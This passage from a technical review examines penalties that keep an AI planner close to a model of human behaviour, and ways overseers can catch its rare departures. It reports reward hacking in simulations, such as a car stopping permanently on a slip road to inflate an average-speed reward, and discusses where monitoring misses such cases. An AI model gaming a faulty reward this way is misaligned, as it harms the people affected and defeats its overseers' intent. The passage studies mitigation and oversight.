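where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. The proof subtracts r times the true reward from the designer's reward, which leaves an error with a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in occupancy can shift the average of that error by no more than the square root of its variance times χ². If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, for example, a measured gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, while a measured gain of 0.5 guarantees nothing.

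They tested the idea in simulations where the designer's reward was faulty. The traffic task is the closest to a human-regularised planner. Its base policy imitates the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people drive, and its faulty reward is the average speed of all cars. Without a limit on divergence, a car on the slip road learned to stop permanently, which let the motorway traffic flow freely but trapped the cars behind it. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

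| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Limiting occupancy made a large difference for insulin treatment, where KL on actions brought no improvement over the base policy. In traffic, KL on actions achieved 70% of the possible improvement, and χ² on occupancy raised this to 84%. For a language model that answers single prompts, limits on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. In that setting, χ² scored 16.94, KL 16.81 and the base policy 16.37.

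Each figure is the median of five training runs at the best penalty weight, which the team chose using the true reward. A designer without the true reward could not choose the weight that way. The results are also average rewards, so they do not show what the planners did in rare states.

The practical version of the method is also weaker in rare states than the theorem suggests. A network has to estimate the occupancy ratios by learning to distinguish the planner's states from the base policy's. Extreme ratios made training unstable, so Laidlaw and colleagues capped the penalty for any single state and action. They also dropped the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the overall divergence, which could entirely remove a state that arises once in 10,000 decisions.

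A χ² limit on occupancy may not fully deal with sparse states. It forbids a planner from entering any state that the base policy never enters, but that occupancy is measured by running the base policy, which may itself enter states that people avoid. If the base policy crashes often, for example, the limit will treat crashes as familiar states. A designer could compare the planner's states with human records instead, but the network would then have to estimate from limited data whether people avoid an unrecorded state or just seldom reach it.

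### When no penalty weight works

A penalty that prevents a planner from exploiting its reward is still useless if it also prevents every real improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often this happens with occupancy penalties. In each of four small grid worlds, they trained a safe reference policy, a good policy that learned from the true reward, and a hacking policy that exploited a flaw in the observed reward. They then looked for a penalty weight at which the good policy scored higher than both others.

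Let J be a policy's observed reward and D its divergence from the reference. The good policy beats the reference if the penalty weight λ is less than (J_good − J_ref)/D_good. If the hack is further from the reference than the good policy, the good policy beats it when λ is greater than (J_hack − J_good)/(D_hack − D_good). Suppose the good policy gains 2 units over the reference with a divergence of 4, and the hack gains 5 with a divergence of 8. Then no λ works, because it would have to be both below 0.5 and above 0.75. If the hack has the higher reward and is no further from the reference than the good policy, no positive λ works.

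The table shows the share of ten training runs for which a suitable λ existed, under two ways of turning learned action values into probabilities. One is a softmax, in which an action's probability rises smoothly with its value. The other takes the best action 95% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

| Action rule and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
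|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly best action, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly best action, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The poor results for Tomato Watering appear to conflict with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose occupancy penalty worked very well on a similar task. The choice of reference policy probably explains much of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then added a 10% chance of random actions, so the best policy was close to the reference. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy that had stopped learning early, in a version of the task without the flaw. An occupancy penalty seems to work when good behaviour is closer to the reference than bad behaviour is. A human reference won't always meet this condition, because a brilliant rescue and a dangerous stunt may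 be equally rare among people.

The test compares only three policies in each run, so it doesn't show whether a penalised planner could find a smaller improvement. Also, none of the reference policies was a model of people.

### Lists of candidates

The planner could instead choose freely, but only among actions that are likely under the human model. The Diplomacy agent of Jacob and colleagues is limited to 30 actions per player, and Matilda rescores the 16 chess moves that Maia-3 ranks highest.

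Carlson reports how often such a list contains the move that the person actually played. Maia-3's top 16 moves include it in 99.9% of decisions by players rated 2500–2800 and 99.7% of decisions by players rated above 3000. Players above 3000 are well outside the range in which Maia-3 is reliable. The fully trained Matilda's log loss is 21.9% lower than Maia-3's for them, but only 0.5% lower for players rated 2500–2600. Maia-3's move probabilities are therefore inaccurate for elite players, but its list rarely omits the move they played. This shows that a list can be sound despite errors in the anchor's probabilities, at least when the states are only moderately unfamiliar.

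This is easier in chess than in most tasks, because a typical position has only about 30 legal moves. But with a failure rate of 0.3%, a player who makes 40 moves would still play at least one move from outside the list in about 11% of games. A strict list would make all those moves impossible, including any that saved the game. Matilda keeps unlisted moves possible by leaving their scores unchanged.

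A list also places no limit on what the planner does with the actions on it. If the sixteenth move has a human probability of one in a thousand, the planner can play it every time, at a local divergence of 6.9 nats. A fixed-length list also stays the same length even if people would consider only two of its actions. A designer could instead admit only actions with a human probability above 1%. This would keep out the one-in-a-thousand move. If the anchor spread its probability evenly over 1,000 actions, the list would be empty, which would signal the system to ask for help or fall back on a safe default.

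### A penalty weight that varies by state

A constant λ lets departures grow with the stakes, so a designer could make λ increase with the stakes. One rule sets λ to the larger of 0.1 and the value gap divided by ln 10. In the two-action example, the planner would then take the rarer action 5.5% of the time at a gap of 0.01 and 12.5% at a gap of 0.1, as before. But for any gap above 0.23, even one of 100, it would take the rarer action 34% of the time, with a local divergence of 0.42 nats.

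This rule works as a smooth ratio cap of 10 and limits the harm from errors in the value estimates. An action that the planner overrates by 50 units is no more likely than one that it overrates by 0.5. The drawback is that the rule also restrains the planner most when planning is most valuable. When the gap is 1, the planner gains about 0.29 units over the anchor, compared with 0.95 at a constant λ of 0.1.

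Deciding how λ should depend on the amount of human data is harder. Raising λ in states with little data makes the planner follow the anchor more closely where the anchor is least reliable. In the earlier example of 20 equally likely actions, one of which has a value 1 higher than the rest, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 cuts the probability of the best action from 99.9% to 5.5%. The planner then acts almost at random, which no driver would do. Lowering λ in these states avoids this, but makes the planner rely more on value estimates that may be just as unreliable there.

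Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from recorded data, has a similar problem and also uses limits on actions or occupancy. But Laidlaw and colleagues note that those limits address gaps in the data, while their own address a faulty reward. They leave open whether offline methods would help with a faulty reward. A planner in a state with little data may have both problems. Any rule based on data coverage must also measure coverage independently of the anchor's confidence, since some anchors are most confident far from their data.

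### Errors that every limit inherits

A different limit that compares the planner with the anchor can narrow the gap but not close it, because it still allows the planner to copy the anchor's mistakes. Suppose the anchor gives a probability of 0.1% to an action that people never take, and the planner rates this action 2 units above the rest. A KL penalty of 0.1 lets the planner take it almost every time. A ratio cap of 10 allows it 1% of the time, the χ² penalty 2%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 up to 10%.

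One advantage of ratio caps over KL limits is that they can be chained. If the anchor gives every action at most e times its human probability, and the planner gives it at most c times the anchor's probability, then the planner gives it at most c·e times its human probability. However, the usual way of training an anchor puts no limit on e. The pessimistic imitator that asks for help would in theory keep e at 1, but no one has built a full version.

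A ratio cap also partly counters the strategy of waiting for a new event. In the traffic-light example, the anchor assigns a probability of one in a thousand to driving through the first red light after a blue one. A KL budget of 10 nats lets the planner do this with certainty, while a ratio cap of 10 lets it do so only 1% of the time. If the planner stops, the program that predicted driving through loses its weight. If the reward-seeking program needed 100 extra bits, the cap would make its behaviour practically impossible, whereas a 10-nat budget would still allow it about 14% of the time.

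The stricter limits do worse when the anchor gives a low probability to what people would do. Every human driver would brake for an overturned lorry, but suppose the anchor mostly holds its speed and gives braking a probability of 5%. If braking is better by 1, the planner with an ordinary KL penalty brakes 99.9% of the time and the χ² planner brakes 53% of the time (last row of the two-action table). The planner with a ratio cap of 10 brakes only half the time, because the cap limits it to ten times the anchor's probability.

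## How could an overseer find such departures before they matter?

Every limit on divergence leaves some departures possible, so an overseer must still find the states where they occur. Engineers who compute an average divergence already have the local divergence for each decision, so they can report much more than the average.

### Reporting the tail

In an earlier example, a planner with one critical decision in 10,000 had the same average divergence, 0.00055 nats, as a planner that departed slightly from human behaviour in every state. The full distribution distinguishes them, because the first planner has a median of 0.00025 nats and a maximum of 3.0. Its 99.9th percentile is also 0.00025 nats, since the critical state is rarer than one in 1,000, so an overseer who checked only that percentile could miss the departure. The mean over the highest 0.01% of decisions does reveal it, and engineers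 can list the states behind that figure for the overseer to inspect.

Engineers can also group decisions by stakes. In this example, decisions with a value gap below 0.1 average 0.00025 nats, and those with a larger gap average 3.0. The values should come from a separate evaluator, such as a strong chess engine, because a planner that overlooks a danger may rate all its actions about equally, which would put the state in the low-stakes group.

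Grouping states by distance from human data needs more care, because low local divergence indicates human-like behaviour only in states close to that data.

Smaller groups of moves also give less precise results. When Zhang and colleagues measure how accurately their chess program Allie predicts human moves, the margin of error is 0.1 percentage points over all moves but 4.1 points for en passant, a rare pawn capture. The larger margin implies a sample of only about 480 such captures. Adaptive search raised accuracy on them from 70.4% to 71.0%, a change far too small to distinguish from chance.

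### How many decisions does it take?

If a state arises with probability p per decision, the chance of seeing it at least once in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This chance reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. An overseer therefore needs about 30,000 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing a state that arises once in 10,000, and about 300,000 to see it 30 times on average. The 95% applies to each state separately, so if there are 100 different states of this rarity, a test of 30,000 decisions will miss about five of them.

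Engineers can compute the local divergence from one sighting, because they can read off the action probabilities of both the planner and the human model. They need more sightings to learn how the planner behaves across a class of similar situations. If it takes the unusual action in 15 of 30, the margin of error on that share is still about 18 percentage points.

A chess program can play the roughly 7,500 games that produce 300,000 decisions, but physical testing is much harder. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) consider a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying, the company would have to test it for at least 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, it would need about 300 million miles without an accident.

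### Collecting hard cases

Testers can avoid much of this effort by collecting rare situations in advance, as Cornelisse and colleagues did with their 200 hardest driving scenes. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset from Waymo, contains 4,021 segments of situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. The segments last about 12 hours in total, so finding them by chance would take at least 40,000 hours of driving if that percentage refers to time. The benchmark scores a planner by how closely its path matches those human raters prefer, rather than treating the recorded driver's choice as the only correct one.

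Even a collection of rare cases can contain few extreme ones. *nuReasoning* (2026) provides 20,000 driving clips that experts confirmed as unusual, but only 0.4%, or about 80, fall in the highest of its three scoring bands. Collections also contain only situations that someone has recorded and recognised as difficult, so a planner may encounter a new one that no one thought to include.

### Searching for failures

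Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail. Their simulated humanoid fell once in about 110,000 episodes, too rarely to provide enough training examples. They therefore trained the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, and used it to choose where to test the final version. The typical number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid, and from 1,000 to 5 for a simulated car.

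Steered testing can also estimate how often failures occur. If the tester samples a situation 100 times as often as it naturally arises, each failure in it counts as one hundredth of a failure. With this correction, called importance sampling, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

The method relies on weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final one. That may not hold for a human-regularised planner whose training starts from a copy of the anchor, because its earliest versions depart from the anchor least. The same planner with a lower λ might provide better examples. With fixed action values, lowering λ never reduces the piKL policy's divergence from the anchor in any state. In the two-action example, the planner takes the rarer action half the time at a gap of 0.29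 when λ is 0.1, and at a gap of 0.06 when λ is 0.02. A predictor could then learn from departures in milder and more common states.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulation, a car cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs each, one search method caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and another in 3.1%, or nine runs. The first method mostly found one pattern of failure, and its noise was far less likely to occur than the second method's. Of the second method's nine collisions, four were physically unavoidable and five were planner failures. A search that causes many collisions has therefore not necessarily found the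 failures most likely to occur in use.

Rare failures may also cluster in a few recognisable situations. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in simple mathematics problems. In one problem, 82% of a language model's failures occurred when the fraction 2/7 was present. Testing such values more often reduced the number of model runs needed by a factor of up to 156.

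Another method works towards extreme cases in stages. Each stage keeps the most extreme 10% of a sample, for example, and generates new cases similar to them. Four stages reach the one-in-10,000 level with about 2,000 evaluations, at 500 per stage. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. Its estimates are for artificially generated prompts, not real use.

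Local divergence could measure severity for a planner, but the method works only if severity rises gradually on the way to the worst cases. If a dangerous state is surrounded only by ordinary ones, the early stages won't show where to look.

### Extrapolating from ordinary samples

With statistical extrapolation, an overseer does not have to find the rare case. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability p that each test query would produce a harmful response. Even when no harmful response appears, p varies between queries. The researchers took the ten highest values, transformed each into −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare they were.

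Suppose the line gives a p of 0.1% for the riskiest query in 100 and 1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, p will be about 4.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that the test queries and later queries came from the same distribution.

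Even under that assumption, the forecast can be much too low if the test sample happens to miss a dangerous kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven language models tested, it underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word.

Critical states present this problem. In the example at the start of this section, a sample of 1,000 decisions would probably contain only states with a local divergence of 0.00025 nats. A line fitted to those values would not predict a divergence of 3 nats. Extrapolation is better suited to risks that grow gradually across the sampled states.

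Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the system itself so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast from its ordinary behaviour. In a grid world with rare traps, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and improved the agent's performance. They did not test whether people found the agent easier to predict.

### Showing overseers the critical states

Once engineers have found the important states, they can show them to the overseer. Huang and colleagues tested this with 60 online participants and two simulated highway-driving policies. One policy crashed every 700 time steps on average and the other every 640, but the second also failed in a few simple situations that the first could handle. One group saw each policy's actions in ten critical states, another watched a minute of driving, and the third saw randomly chosen states. Participants then rated how likely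 they would be to take control in each of nine situations, seven of them critical.

People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference. Answers to a direct question about trust showed a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant. Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy, so it raised their trust in the worse one too.

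In an earlier experiment with 72 people and the video game Pong, participants lost trust when a policy took a wrong action in a critical state. Their trust did not fall significantly when an important state was missing from the set. Almost half of those who had seen the policy act correctly in similar states would still have taken control.

Huang and colleagues' method can miss dangerous states, which is a serious weakness for finding departures early. They selected critical states using the policy's own value estimates, so the selection omits any danger the policy fails to recognise. They also drew the states from 10,000 time steps of driving per policy, and a state that arises on average once in 10,000 steps has only a 63% chance of appearing in such a sample. An overseer of a human-regularised planner would therefore need states from a separate evaluator and from failure search, as well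 as those with the highest local divergence.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes related methods that show the sequence of events around an important state or identify the states that most affected the agent's training.

### Asking overseers to predict

Huang and colleagues asked people when they would intervene, rather than what the policy would do. The decisive test for a human-regularised planner would compare the planner, the anchor and real people in the same states, and ask overseers to predict the planner's action beforehand. All of these comparisons are needed. A planner close to the anchor is not necessarily close to people, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, and an overseer may misjudge what people would do.

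Observing more ordinary behaviour cannot replace this test. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work. Two internal models of the disease fit everything an observer has seen. If patients then start taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure, the AI will choose one treatment under the first model and the other under the second. The observer cannot rule out either choice here, although in some other cases she can rule out certain actions.

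A test could use 100 states from each combination of high or low stakes and plentiful or scarce human data. With 30 people choosing an action in each state, it would need 12,000 human choices. Before seeing the planner's choice, overseers would estimate how likely it is to take each action, and they would also forecast what people would do. If they forecast people well but the planner badly, the planner's departures from human behaviour are the likely cause. If they forecast both badly, the states may be hard to judge. Repeating the test with a planner of similar strength that isn't regularised towards human behaviour would show whether regularisation makes a planner easier to forecast when the stakes are high.

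Two recent studies could serve as models for parts of this design. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), 25 people watched the first 20 steps of another person's behaviour and predicted the next five actions. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 1,250 people which of two social media posts an algorithm would rank higher. People were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it as they would. For other algorithms they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

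"Drive as a sensible person would" may be such a concept. A planner that stops doing so when the estimated gain is large enough follows a more complicated rule, and people may predict its behaviour well only while the stakes are low. Popowski and colleagues did not test this, because their participants compared posts that the algorithm ranked far apart.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that when the stakes are high, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them, because people misjudge where the models will succeed. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system seems, but this would not reveal such errors, because an overseer who has seen only ordinary states may feel confident and still be wrong.

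No published study appears to have tested how well overseers predict a human-regularised planner in critical or sparse states. It is therefore unknown whether anchoring makes a planner easier to predict in those states, or whether showing overseers its largest departures would help them predict it.

Chess would be an easy place to start because the stakes and people's choices are already known for the most common endgame positions that Anderson and colleagues studied. Researchers could leave some of those positions out when training an anchor, so the anchor would have little data on them but the researchers would still have a record of what people played. They would then need only the planner's moves and the overseers' forecasts.
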